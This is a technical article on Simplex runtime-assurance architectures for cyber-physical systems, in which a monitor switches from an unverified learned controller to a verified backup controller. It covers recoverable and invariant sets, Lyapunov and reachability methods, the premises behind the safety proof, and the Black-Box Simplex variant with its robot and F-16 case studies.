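# Simplex architectures, backup controllers and the assumption that a fallback is always available

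## What a Simplex architecture is

A Simplex architecture uses two controllers to run a machine, one capable and one trusted. The capable controller, which nobody has proved safe, runs the machine most of the time, while the simpler, trusted one stands by. A third component monitors the machine and switches to the trusted controller when leaving the capable one in charge would be dangerous. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the design in the 1990s for industrial and military systems, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft, cars and robots. It is an early and influential form of runtime assurance, which keeps a system safe by monitoring it as it runs and overriding unsafe commands, instead of proving the whole controller safe beforehand.

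Suppose a neural network drives a small vehicle towards a wall. The network learned to drive from examples, it usually drives well, and no one can say for certain what it will do next. It is the *advanced controller*. A second program can do nothing except apply the brakes, and that is the *backup controller*. Between these two and the motor sits the *monitor*, which checks each command from the network and decides which controller the motor obeys. (The names vary a good deal. Engineers also speak of a baseline or safety controller, and of a decision module.)

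In control engineering, the *state* of a machine is the list of numbers that matter for what happens next. For this vehicle, those are its speed and its distance from the wall. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) write that rule as x⁺ = F(x, u) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, where x is the present state, u is the command and x⁺ is the state one time step later. A *controller* is any rule that picks a command from the state.

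Reinforcement learning is one way to get such a rule without writing it by hand. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself until its actions earn a high total reward over time. Researchers call the resulting rule a *policy*, which is much the same thing as a controller. A policy can earn a high reward on average and still do something terrible in a state it rarely encountered in training.

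### One control cycle

The vehicle's computer repeats a short loop many times a second. It reads the sensors to estimate the state, and the advanced controller proposes a command. The monitor then checks that command, and the motor receives either it or one from the backup controller.

Suppose the vehicle is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s², and the loop runs every 50 milliseconds. The network keeps issuing commands to accelerate at 2 m/s². The monitor calculates where the vehicle would be at the end of the cycle if the command were carried out, and whether the brakes could still stop it before the wall. Braking to a stop from speed v takes v²/10 metres.

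| Cycle | Speed after the command | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 m/s | 11.50 m | 10.20 m | command applied |
| 2 | 10.2 m/s | 10.99 m | 10.40 m | command applied |
| 3 | 10.3 m/s | 10.48 m | 10.61 m | brakes take over |

The third command never reaches the motor. The backup controller starts braking from the state at the end of the second cycle, with 10.99 metres left, and the vehicle stops about 59 centimetres from the wall. The monitor switches controllers before anything has gone wrong, because one more cycle would take the vehicle out of the *recoverable* states, those from which the backup controller can still keep it safe. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) defines the switch the same way, with the backup controller taking over when the machine is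 in danger of leaving its safe region within the next update period.

After this *handover*, the backup controller stays in charge for a while. Many designs later return control to the advanced controller, which is called *reverse switching*. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) considers learned controllers for path-following robots, and its monitor switches back once the system is safe and stable. A human can also fill the advanced controller's role, as the pilot does in the F-16's ground-collision system, which works on the same principle.

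### Upgrading machines that cannot stop

The design began with a problem in software maintenance. Factories and armed forces had working control systems that nobody dared to change. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had improved a plant's yield and quality on a pilot line. The plant never adopted the improvement because the technician who had written the control code had left, the last attempt to modify the code had shut down the whole process at a cost of thousands of dollars, and the line manager talked management out of trying again.

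The Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, is designed to let a system survive a bad upgrade. A new module starts up next to the old one and receives the same inputs. At first the system monitors the new module's output without using it. The system switches the new module on and the old one off only after that output has settled. Where a fault could do physical damage, engineers can add a trusted "safety unit". The new software has to communicate through this unit with everything outside its own subsystem, so the unit can restrict it to safe operation.

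Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that topples unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audience members rewrote the control software while the pendulum was balancing and added any bugs they liked. According to the report, their changes could improve control but could not make it worse. The demonstration is good, but it covers only the bugs the audience thought of, on a machine whose safe states engineers know very well.

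Danbing Seto and others then took the technique into industry. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process that deposits thin films. Crenshaw's dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), which Sha supervised, lists a diving controller and an F-16 flight controller among the other early case studies.

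*Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) turned the upgrade technique into a general argument about reliability. Sha doubted the belief, held by many engineers, that software becomes more robust when several teams write different programs for the same job, because their mistakes will differ. He examined how reliability depends on a program's complexity and on the resources available for developing it. If a fixed budget is split evenly among three complicated programs, each gets only a third of the development effort. Sha's alternative was to keep one complicated program for performance and guard it with a simple one. He called this a forward recovery approach, meaning roughly that the system handles an error by continuing from its current state. An aircraft has to recover this way because, unlike a database, it can't be restored to an earlier state.

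The standard early example is the Boeing 777. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a complex main controller that gives highly optimised behaviour over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller runs at the same time, using the control laws of the older 747 to keep the aircraft inside that simpler design's flight envelope. The 747 had carried passengers for 25 years when the 777 entered service in 1995, so confidence in the backup was presumably based on experience as well as analysis.

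### How it differs from spare copies and from filters

The 777 also has plain redundancy. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy for all the hardware: the computers, the electrical and hydraulic power, and the communication paths. Three copies protect well against parts breaking, but not against a design mistake, because every copy contains it.

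Voting among copies also causes what Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If three computers vote and an engineer improves one, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If the engineer improves two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the correct one. Simplex avoids this by not requiring its two controllers to agree. They are *analytically redundant*, meaning their outputs can differ considerably as long as both satisfy the same requirements. For example, an oxygen mask is much less comfortable than a pressurised cabin, but both keep passengers alive.

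A different family of designs corrects the advanced controller's command and leaves that controller in charge. Hobbs and colleagues say such a *safety filter* aims to keep its output as close as possible to the desired command while still being safe. In the third cycle above, where the Simplex monitor braked, a filter would have cut the acceleration from 2 to about 0.7 metres per second every second, the most that still left room to stop.

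*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) blends the two controllers' outputs by using their weighted sum as the command. In a classical Simplex design, the weights switch from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 at the handover. Blending also allows values in between, which makes the transition gentler. But the average of two sensible commands may not be sensible. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands would send the vehicle into the tree.

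Engineers disagree about whether a filter or a switch is better. Hobbs and colleagues cite smooth, minimally invasive corrections as one reason for the growing popularity of runtime assurance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) are more critical of filters in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They argue that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region can turn a filter's correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators. For many machines, a filter also has to solve a hard optimisation problem in every cycle, and the solver may finish late or find no solution. A switch needs less computation at the critical moment, provided that someone has worked out beforehand which states the backup controller can handle safely. But the handover is abrupt, and control can switch repeatedly between the two controllers.

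### Why it appeals for neural networks

In software engineering, a system's *trusted base* is the part its safety depends on. In a Simplex design the advanced controller lies outside the trusted base, so a proof has to cover only the monitor, the backup controller and whatever those two rely on. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification therefore gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. For a neural network retrained every few weeks, avoiding repeated verification may matter more than keeping it simple. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should not replace having some initial confidence in the advanced controller.

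Simplex architectures were attractive partly because verifying complex software takes so much work. Jackson and colleagues cite a verified operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines that took some 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Easier proofs would weaken that argument but not the second one, which is that some software has no specification to check it against. People use machine learning for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian because nobody can write down exactly which images should count as one.

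Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, treat neural networks as untrustworthy by definition, for reasons that include inputs unlike the training data, deliberate attacks and late answers. They built the design for a small rover and a rotary pendulum, with both controllers on a single chip. An underlying layer of software called a hypervisor divides the chip into two isolated domains so that the backup controller can keep running if the network crashes. The network runs in one domain under an ordinary operating system. The other holds the monitor, the backup controller, and the code that reads the sensors and drives the motors.

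The trusted base is not always small. A monitor that checks the distance to a wall needs a measurement of that distance. On a self-driving car, the measurement may come from a perception system full of large neural networks, which then belongs to the trusted base whether or not anyone can verify it. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for such a car cannot be simple enough to verify and also detect every real obstacle while rarely braking without cause. Simplex greatly reduces the problem of trusting a learned controller, but it helps much less with learned perception.

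### Current work

Researchers are still building on the design. Jäger and colleagues tested it on a wheeled delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of its path. The advanced controller was a neural network trained to imitate recorded human driving, and the backup was a simple path-following rule with two settings. In three runs over an urban test track, the backup took over about once per run, not counting activations at the start and end of the track. No intervention lasted longer than 1.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from its path. In separate tests on circular tracks, the monitor took an average of 0.028 milliseconds and a maximum of 4.13 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond cycle.

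Those circular tests also show that safety depends on how far ahead the monitor looks. Looking one cycle ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis. On the real robot, with faults injected on purpose, the same setting let the robot stray more than five metres off the path. Every configuration stayed within the limit only when the monitor looked 15 cycles ahead. The three runs with a well-behaved network are encouraging, but the fault tests are better evidence of how well the safety mechanism works.

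Sha and others had already built Perception Simplex for self-driving cars, in which a verifiable obstacle detector overrides the learned one when it misses an obstacle. Its only possible response is a full stop, which can make the car very cautious. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues, 2026) softens this approach. Its safety layer first sends the violated constraints back to the learned system, and overrides it only if its second proposal also fails the check.

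The idea has also spread beyond vehicles. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) uses Simplex as a model for AI-managed communication networks, which still lack a corresponding layer. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the final safeguard in machines that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They say this separates capability from authority, so that however capable a model becomes, it controls the physical machine only while the monitor's conditions hold. Their paper is a research agenda, and most of the other recent work consists of prototypes, so this work is evidence of interest in Simplex more than of how well it performs in service.

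All of these designs depend on the backup controller when the main controller can't be trusted. In the safety proof of Bansal and colleagues, the learned system's first or second proposal goes through only if a sound check has approved it, so those cases are easy. If both proposals fail, the proof assumes that from every state in a certain set, the safety layer can produce at least one safe action, and that this action leads to another state in the set. This assumption is plausible for a vehicle with good brakes and a clear view of a wall, but less so for an aircraft, which cannot stop in flight, or for a car whose safest available action is to stop in a live traffic lane. Whether the fallback is available whenever it is needed depends on the machine, the moment of the switch and the state that follows it.

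## Recoverable states and the argument that the fallback is always available

A state is *admissible* if it breaks no safety rule at this moment, even if it may lead to a violation later. If the rule is that a car must not hit a wall, every state with some distance left is admissible, at any speed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which is in an admissible state even though braking can no longer prevent the crash.

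A monitor must check that the state is *recoverable*, which is a stricter test than checking that it is *admissible*, or not yet unsafe. A state is recoverable if it is admissible and the backup controller, taking over from there, can keep the system admissible from then on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) defines the two terms this way.

### The braking example

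A car moving at v = 20 m/s whose brakes can slow it at b = 5 m/s² needs v²/(2b) = 40 metres to stop. If the wall is 30 metres away, the state is admissible, because the car has not yet hit the wall, but it is not recoverable. Even with the brakes fully on, the car hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. To avoid the collision, it needed to brake at least half a second earlier, when the wall was at least 40 metres away.

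A monitor that checked only whether the next state was admissible would act even later. If the control loop runs every 50 milliseconds, the car covers a metre per cycle, so this monitor would leave the advanced controller in charge until about one metre remained. The car would then hit the wall at more than 19.7 m/s, hardly slower than with no monitor. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) rejects the next-state check because machines have inertia, and by the time the next state is bad it may be too late to correct course.

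The car's recoverable states are those in which the distance d to the wall is at least the stopping distance, v²/(2b). Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use essentially the same region for a ground rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The spare distance is h = d − v²/(2b). While the car brakes, d shrinks at v metres per second. The speed falls by b every second, so the stopping distance also shrinks at v metres per second. The spare distance therefore stays constant, and the car stops h metres from the wall. The vehicle in the earlier example stopped 59 centimetres short because that was its spare distance when it began braking.

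### Invariant sets

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves under a given controller. The states with h ≥ 0 form one for the braking car. In the notation of the previous section, where F(x, u) is the next state, let S be the set of admissible states and let β(x) be the backup controller's command in state x. A set R inside S is invariant under the backup controller if

F(x, β(x)) is in R for every x in R.

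Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region as the largest set of this kind, which contains the same states as the definition above. If the backup controller can keep the system admissible for ever from x, it can also do so from the next state, so that state is recoverable too. Conversely, a system that never leaves a set of admissible states is always admissible. Their definition is more useful because it replaces a claim about the whole future with a claim about one step.

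Hobbs and colleagues stress that invariance is a property of the machine and its controller together. If a wet road halves the car's braking to 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s rises to 80 metres and many states are no longer recoverable. A more capable backup controller would make some states recoverable. With a free lane beside the wall, for example, a controller that could steer might save a car that could no longer stop in time. Control theorists call the set of states that at least one possible controller could keep safe the *viability kernel*. The recoverable set of a real backup controller is usually smaller, since engineers choose that controller partly because it is simple enough to verify.

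Recovery is harder to guarantee when other machines are moving too. Two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart may be slightly farther apart than that but closing too fast to turn away. Whether a pair can recover depends on what both aircraft do. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) split each shared safety constraint into two halves. Each robot satisfies its own half without negotiating, and together the halves guarantee the whole constraint. This requires every robot in the group to run the same architecture. Pedestrians and ordinary cars don't run it, so for road traffic the designer has to assume some limit on how badly others can behave.

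### The proof by induction

The monitor in the earlier example passes the advanced controller's command u only if the next state, F(x, u), is recoverable. Otherwise, it applies β(x).

Suppose the system starts in R. The proof shows that if it is in R at the start of any cycle, it is still in R at the end.

- If the monitor allows the advanced controller's command, the next state is in R, because the monitor has just checked that it is.
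- If the monitor rejects the command, the next state is F(x, β(x)), which is in R because R is invariant under the backup controller.

In every cycle, one of these two cases applies, so the system stays in R forever. Every state in R is admissible, so the system never breaks a safety rule.

The proof assumes nothing about the command u, which could come from a neural network, a distracted human or a random number generator. The proof also shows in what sense the fallback is "always available". The monitor never lets the system enter a state that the backup controller couldn't handle, so nobody has to argue separately that the backup will be able to handle the state in which it takes over.

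The same reasoning covers reverse switching. Phan and colleagues return control to the neural network only when the monitor would not immediately switch back to the backup controller. One version checks this by simulating the network for several cycles. The choice of rule affects how often control switches, but in the model it can't affect safety.

A small change extends the proof to wind, slopes and other disturbances. The next state becomes F(x, u, w), where w is a disturbance from some bounded set, and both halves of the proof must hold for every w in that set. If a designer allows for gusts up to 15 m/s, the proof does not cover a gust of 20 m/s. The induction also covers only the states at the ends of cycles. A drone flying at 20 m/s moves a metre between two checks, far enough to clip a thin pole even if both checked states are fine, so a complete proof must also cover the motion between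 checks.

Phan and colleagues list three ways the monitor can make its check. It can simulate the machine for one cycle, compute every state the machine could reach in one cycle, or switch whenever the state comes within a safety margin of the edge of R. The last takes the least computation. For a car at 20 m/s that can accelerate at a = 2 m/s², the spare distance h shrinks by at most v(1 + a/b) = 28 metres per second, or 1.4 metres per cycle. A monitor that switches when h drops below about 1.4 metres therefore doesn't need to check the command.

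In the multi-agent design, Mehmood and colleagues calculate the margin from the rate of change at the start of the cycle. The car in this example speeds up during the cycle, so it loses 1.4035 metres in the worst case, and a margin calculated this way would be 3.5 millimetres too small. Any engineer would add more than that for safety, but a proof is valid only if the margin holds for the whole cycle.

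### Computing the set for a linear system

For the braking car, a little algebra gives the recoverable set. The classical general method applies to linear systems, which obey ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x measures how far the machine is from a resting point, ẋ is the rate at which x changes, u is the control input, and A and B are fixed matrices. The backup controller is also linear, u = Kx, so the system follows ẋ = (A + BK)x while this controller is active.

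The method is to find an energy-like function V(x) = xᵀPx, where the matrix P makes V positive everywhere except at the resting point. If V never rises under the backup controller, the states with V(x) ≤ c form an invariant set, because the system could leave it only by raising V. Such a V is called a *Lyapunov function*. The set is an ellipsoid, or an ellipse if the state has only two variables.

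Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, give two conditions on P, taking c = 1. The first makes V fall over time:

P(A + BK) + (A + BK)ᵀP = −Q, for some positive-definite matrix Q.

The second condition keeps the ellipsoid inside the admissible states. Suppose each safety rule has the form aᵢᵀx ≤ 1. The largest value aᵢᵀx takes on the ellipsoid is √(aᵢᵀP⁻¹aᵢ), so every point in the ellipsoid satisfies every rule exactly when aᵢᵀP⁻¹aᵢ ≤ 1 for each i. Wang and colleagues credit this result to Seto and Sha (1999).

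In a small example of the method, a cart must stay within one metre of the middle of its track. Its position is p metres, its velocity is v metres per second, and a motor sets its acceleration. The backup controller commands an acceleration of −p − v, which pulls the cart towards the middle and damps its motion. One suitable function is V = 1.5p² + pv + v². Its rate of change is −(p² + v²), so it always falls, and the largest ellipse of this shape that fits on the track is V ≤ 1.25. Another function, V = 2.5p² + pv + v², changes at the rate −(p − v)² and so never rises. It allows the ellipse V ≤ 2.25, whose area is about a third larger and is the largest that any ellipse can achieve for this controller.

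| Position and speed | First ellipse | Largest ellipse | Farthest the cart gets under the backup controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m, 0.5 m/s | inside | inside | 0.64 m |
| 0.9 m, 0.2 m/s | outside | inside | 0.92 m |
| 0.9 m, 0.3 m/s | outside | outside | 0.94 m |
| 0.9 m, 1.0 m/s | outside | outside | 1.20 m |

All four states are admissible, and all but the last are recoverable. Neither ellipse contains the third state, so a monitor using either one would take control away unnecessarily. The method is conservative, which reduces performance.

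Engineers compute P using a *linear matrix inequality*, which requires a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns to be positive definite. In the first condition above, P multiplies K, and both are unknown, so the condition isn't linear. Solving for P⁻¹ and KP⁻¹ instead makes it linear. The search is then a convex problem, so a solver can find the largest ellipsoid without getting stuck at a local optimum.

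Abdi and colleagues describe how this produces the backup controller and its recoverable set together, and mention automated landing manoeuvres for an F-16 as one of the more complicated applications. Actuator limits are further constraints, and they matter even for the cart, because the larger ellipse is valid only if the motor can deliver an acceleration of 1.58 m/s².

Recent papers extend the method. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) computes an ellipsoid that stays invariant under bounded disturbances, along with the controller that keeps it invariant. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) adds a deadline for returning to normal operation and converts it into a minimum rate at which V must fall. If the worst recoverable state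 is four times as far from the resting point as the edge of the normal region, and the system has 20 cycles to return, V must fall by about 13% per cycle.

That formula treats V as if it measured ordinary distance from the resting point. V and that distance can differ a lot when the ellipsoid is very elongated, so a system that meets the required rate may still miss the deadline. The constraints may also have no solution when the deadline is tight. In that case, Adhikary and Dey suggest changing the length of the control cycle or extending the deadline.

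### Nonlinear and high-dimensional systems

Few real machines are linear. Wang and colleagues use a linear model of an inverted pendulum, which replaces the sine of its angle with the angle itself. They suggest keeping the angle within 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, where the error in the sine is at most 1.5%. At larger angles, the ellipsoid calculated from the model no longer describes the real pendulum. In their paper on Black-Box Simplex, Mehmood and colleagues say that there is no direct way to construct a trusted backup controller and monitor when the dynamics or the safety rules are nonlinear, and that this keeps the traditional design from being used more widely.

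The shape of these ellipsoids is also a problem. Jäger and colleagues note that they are always symmetric and convex, while the true boundary may be neither. Even the braking car, with its simple physics, has a recoverable set bounded by a parabola, and any ellipse inside it leaves out most of the useful states.

A *barrier function* allows other shapes. This function, h, is positive inside the set and zero on its edge, like the spare distance in the braking example. A system that moves continuously has to cross the edge to get out, so we only need to show that h never decreases at the edge under the backup controller. This result is Nagumo's theorem. Finding h is difficult. Adhikary and Dey describe the search as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows.

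Even for linear systems, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. MathWorks' documentation page *Linear Matrix Inequalities* estimates that solving one standard type of matrix inequality takes around n⁶ operations for n state variables. Going from the four variables of a pendulum on a cart to the twelve of a simple drone model multiplies the work by 729. This is tolerable because engineers solve the problem once, before the machine runs.

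*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the exact method. It lays a grid over all possible states and works backwards in time from the inadmissible ones. For each grid point, it calculates whether the best available command could still avoid the inadmissible states under the worst possible disturbance. The points where this is possible make up the viability kernel, as accurately as the grid allows, and the calculation also gives the command to use at each one. According to the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), the method handles general nonlinear dynamics and bounded disturbances, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the car needs 10,000 points, a system with six variables needs a trillion, and the twelve-variable drone needs 10²⁴, which is far too many to store.

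*Reachability analysis* lies between the ellipsoid and the full grid. It follows a whole set of states forward under the backup controller, rounding the set outwards at each step so that it misses no reachable state. To prove safety with no time limit, the analysis has to reach a fixpoint, where further steps add no new states. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) explain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that rounding errors accumulate and can prevent the analysis from reaching a fixpoint even when the controller is safe. The analysis then guarantees safety only for the next few seconds. Jäger and colleagues reduce the problem by first proving a small core region stable. They then add states from which the backup controller provably reaches that core, so each new calculation has to cover only a limited time.

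Maderbacher and colleagues also criticize the original Simplex papers and many recent ones for assuming a verified backup controller and a correct switching rule, then proving safety from those assumptions. They consider these assumptions very strong, and think papers make them because safety over unlimited time is so hard to prove. The induction takes only three lines once R is given, but finding R is most of the work. Engineers can avoid some of that work by checking recoverability while the machine runs.

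### The seven premises

The argument that a Simplex design keeps a system safe rests on seven premises:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. The backup controller performs as modelled, on a machine that behaves as modelled.
3. The monitor has a good enough estimate of the state.
4. The switch takes effect in time.
5. The handover itself does no harm.
6. Nothing on the advanced controller's side can disable the monitor, the switch or the backup controller.
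7. The state reached after the switch stays safe for as long as needed.

Conclusion: the system is safe whatever the advanced controller commands.

If all seven premises hold, the conclusion follows, so the probability of an accident is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise fails. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. To reach that figure by this argument alone, each premise could fail on average only about once in seven billion hours. The bound is pessimistic, because a failed premise often does no harm while the advanced controller is behaving well. But it shows that a safety argument that doesn't depend on the advanced controller's commands has to justify the seven premises instead.

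The classical proof contributes most to premise 7. It shows that, in the model, every later state stays admissible indefinitely. But it assumes that the safety rules cover everything that matters. For example, a car that has stopped in a traffic lane satisfies a rule against hitting the obstacle ahead, even though another car may be about to hit it from behind.

The proof assumes premise 1 as the starting point of its induction. A machine can usually check this premise before giving control to the advanced controller. This is trivial for a parked car, but a system that turns on mid-flight has to do more.

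For premise 2, the mathematics shows that the backup controller's rule works on the modelled machine, but it assumes that the real machine matches the model, and damage can make that assumption false. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a cart's damaged wheels have more friction than the original design allowed for, which can make the calculated safe region invalid. They add a second monitor that estimates how far the machine is departing from its model. In 5,000 simulated runs of an aircraft model, it detected the fault within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of cases. With this monitor, their proof needs only a weaker version of premise 2, but it still requires known limits on how much a failure can change the dynamics and assumes that sensors and actuators never fail.

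The proof establishes premise 4 only if the switch takes effect by the next control cycle, because the margin calculated earlier allows for only one more cycle of bad commands. If the brakes take longer than that to respond, the designer has to include the delay in the model, which makes the recoverable set smaller.

Premise 3 is an assumption from the start, since the proof treats x as known. Phan and colleagues state that both of their controllers have access to the full state. They add that a system with incomplete measurements can usually reconstruct the rest of the state from past states and actions, but that this is error-prone. The proof can allow for an error of known size if the monitor checks every state consistent with its measurements, but it can't allow for an obstacle that the sensors missed.

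Premise 5 holds automatically in the model because a handover in the equations is just a different value of u in the next cycle. This is a reason to be suspicious of the premise, since the equations leave out the jolt to a passenger and any stored values in the backup controller that went out of date while the controller was waiting. The proof therefore gives no evidence about handovers on a real machine unless its model includes such effects.

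Premise 6 lies outside the induction. The proof covers every command the advanced controller could issue, but a program that shares a computer with the monitor can also use up processor time or crash the operating system. Abdi and colleagues point out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller, so the guarantee no longer holds if an operating-system fault takes down the monitor or the backup controller.

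Their own design makes the safe command the default. In each cycle the backup controller runs first and places its command in the actuator's queue. The monitor runs last and replaces that command only if it has approved the advanced controller's. If an essential task misses its expected finishing time, a hardware timer restarts the whole computer. The design works only if the restart is quick enough not to disturb the machine being controlled. Nesti and colleagues, who rely on a hypervisor instead, also reserve cache and memory bandwidth so that the neural network can't slow down the safety software.

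Both protections are sensible, but they depend on further assumptions. Abdi and colleagues list nine, including that faults never alter sensor readings and that the monitor and backup controller may stop producing output but never produce a wrong output.

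## Checking a backup plan at every step

The classical design requires engineers to work out, before the machine runs, which states the backup controller can recover from. A monitor can instead check one plan at a time while the machine runs. It always holds a *backup plan*, a stored sequence of commands that it has already confirmed will keep the system safe if followed to the end. It replaces this plan only with one that has passed the same check. Nobody has to calculate the full set of recoverable states, because a checked plan is proof that the system can stay safe from its present state.

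Mehmood and colleagues built Black-Box Simplex on this idea. Their backup controller can be as untrustworthy as the advanced one because it only suggests plans. It can be a neural network, or an optimisation program that sometimes fails to find a good answer. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues point out in the workshop paper *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* that it can even be a controller that outputs one command at a time, because the software can produce a whole plan by running it repeatedly against a simulation of the machine.

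### The algorithm

Each control cycle has five steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command for the present state.
2. The backup controller writes a candidate plan. The plan starts with the proposed command and continues with the backup controller's own commands for reaching safety.
3. The monitor predicts what the machine would do under the candidate plan. If the result is safe, the candidate replaces the stored plan. Otherwise the monitor keeps the stored plan.
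4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and deletes it from the plan. If only one command is left, the monitor keeps it and repeats it in every later cycle.
5. The machine moves to its next state.

The advanced controller never commands the machine directly. Its command gets through only as the first item of an approved plan.

Suppose a car is 36 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s. It can hold its speed or brake at 5 m/s², and each control cycle lasts one second. The advanced controller always commands the car to hold its speed. The first stored plan is to brake for two seconds and then remain stopped.

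| Cycle | Distance and speed | Candidate plan | Distance it needs | Monitor's decision | Command applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 m, 10 m/s | hold, brake, brake, stay | 20 m | accept | hold |
| 2 | 26 m, 10 m/s | hold, brake, brake, stay | 20 m | accept | hold |
| 3 | 16 m, 10 m/s | hold, brake, brake, stay | 20 m | reject | brake (stored plan) |
| 4 | 8.5 m, 5 m/s | hold, brake, stay | 7.5 m | accept | hold |
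| 5 | 3.5 m, 5 m/s | hold, brake, stay | 7.5 m | reject | brake (stored plan) |

The car stops one metre from the wall. In cycle 4 the advanced controller gets control back. Reverse switching needs no separate rule because it happens whenever a new candidate passes. The car would have done the same thing if the backup controller had crashed in cycle 3 or proposed something absurd, or if the check had overrun its deadline, because the plan it followed was already in memory.

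### What the proof requires

A plan is *permanently safe* from a state if every later state is admissible when the machine follows the plan to the end and then repeats the last command forever. In the notation used earlier, let the plan be u₀, u₁, …, uₖ₋₁, and let uᵢ = uₖ₋₁ for every i ≥ k. The plan is permanently safe from x₀ if the states

xᵢ₊₁ = F(xᵢ, uᵢ, wᵢ)

are admissible for every i ≥ 0, whatever disturbances wᵢ occur within the allowed set. For a car, the last command is usually to remain stopped, which raises the separate question of whether the stopping place is safe.

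The safety theorem guarantees that the system stays admissible whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor is *correct*, meaning that it accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is again by induction. If the stored plan is permanently safe now, what remains of it after one command is permanently safe from the next state, and the monitor can replace it only with another permanently safe plan.

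A monitor that rejects every candidate is correct too, though it makes the advanced controller useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, about *transparency*, which gives conditions under which the advanced controller keeps control all the time:

- Every command it proposes leads to a state from which some permanently safe plan exists.
- The backup controller finds a permanently safe plan beginning with that command whenever there is one.
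- The monitor accepts every permanently safe plan, as well as rejecting all others.

These conditions are much harder to meet. No practical optimiser finds every safe plan for a complicated machine, and a monitor that allows for uncertainty will reject some good ones. But the two theorems imply that a poor backup controller only makes the machine switch to its backup plan more often than necessary. The machine becomes dangerous only if the monitor is faulty, the first plan is missing or the model is wrong.

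Checking a backup plan at every step makes the monitor more complicated. It has to simulate the machine, possibly under many disturbances, within one control cycle, whereas the monitor in a classical design may only have to compare one number with a threshold. The simulation code and the model it uses also become part of the trusted base.

### Robots and aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on two simulated problems in which the agents all try to cross the same point. In the first, robots start at rest on a circle of radius 10 and must each reach the opposite side. They may move at up to 2 units per second, and no two may come closer than 1.7 units. Both controllers solve an optimisation problem covering the next ten steps of 0.3 seconds each. The advanced controller steers the robots towards their targets, and the backup controller steers them out of the circle. To make the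 controllers unreliable, the researchers limited the number of iterations the optimiser could run.

With seven robots, the backup controller proposed an unsafe plan at step 11. The monitor rejected it, and the plan stored from the previous step brought all seven out safely. In a stress test with twelve robots, the monitor fell back on stored plans ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units to each other.

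The monitor's test for permanent safety in this study can accept an unsafe plan. It checks the distances between robots while the plan runs, then checks that the straight lines along which they would coast afterwards do not cross. Two robots travelling in opposite directions on parallel lines one unit apart would pass the second check, but they would come within one unit of each other when the minimum safe distance is 1.7. This flaw probably made no difference to robots spreading outwards from a circle, and it is easy to fix by calculating how close the coasting robots would get. But the safety theorem assumes a correct monitor, and even a short, sensible-looking test can be wrong.

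The second problem uses a detailed model of the F-16 fighter with 16 state variables per aircraft. The aircraft start evenly spaced on a circle, all heading for its centre at 807 feet per second. The backup controller comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. There were good reasons not to trust it here. Researchers had compressed its original lookup table, which took up hundreds of gigabytes, into neural networks, with some loss. The system was also designed for encounters between two aircraft, and its turn instructions assume an aircraft that starts turning at once, whereas an F-16 has to roll first.

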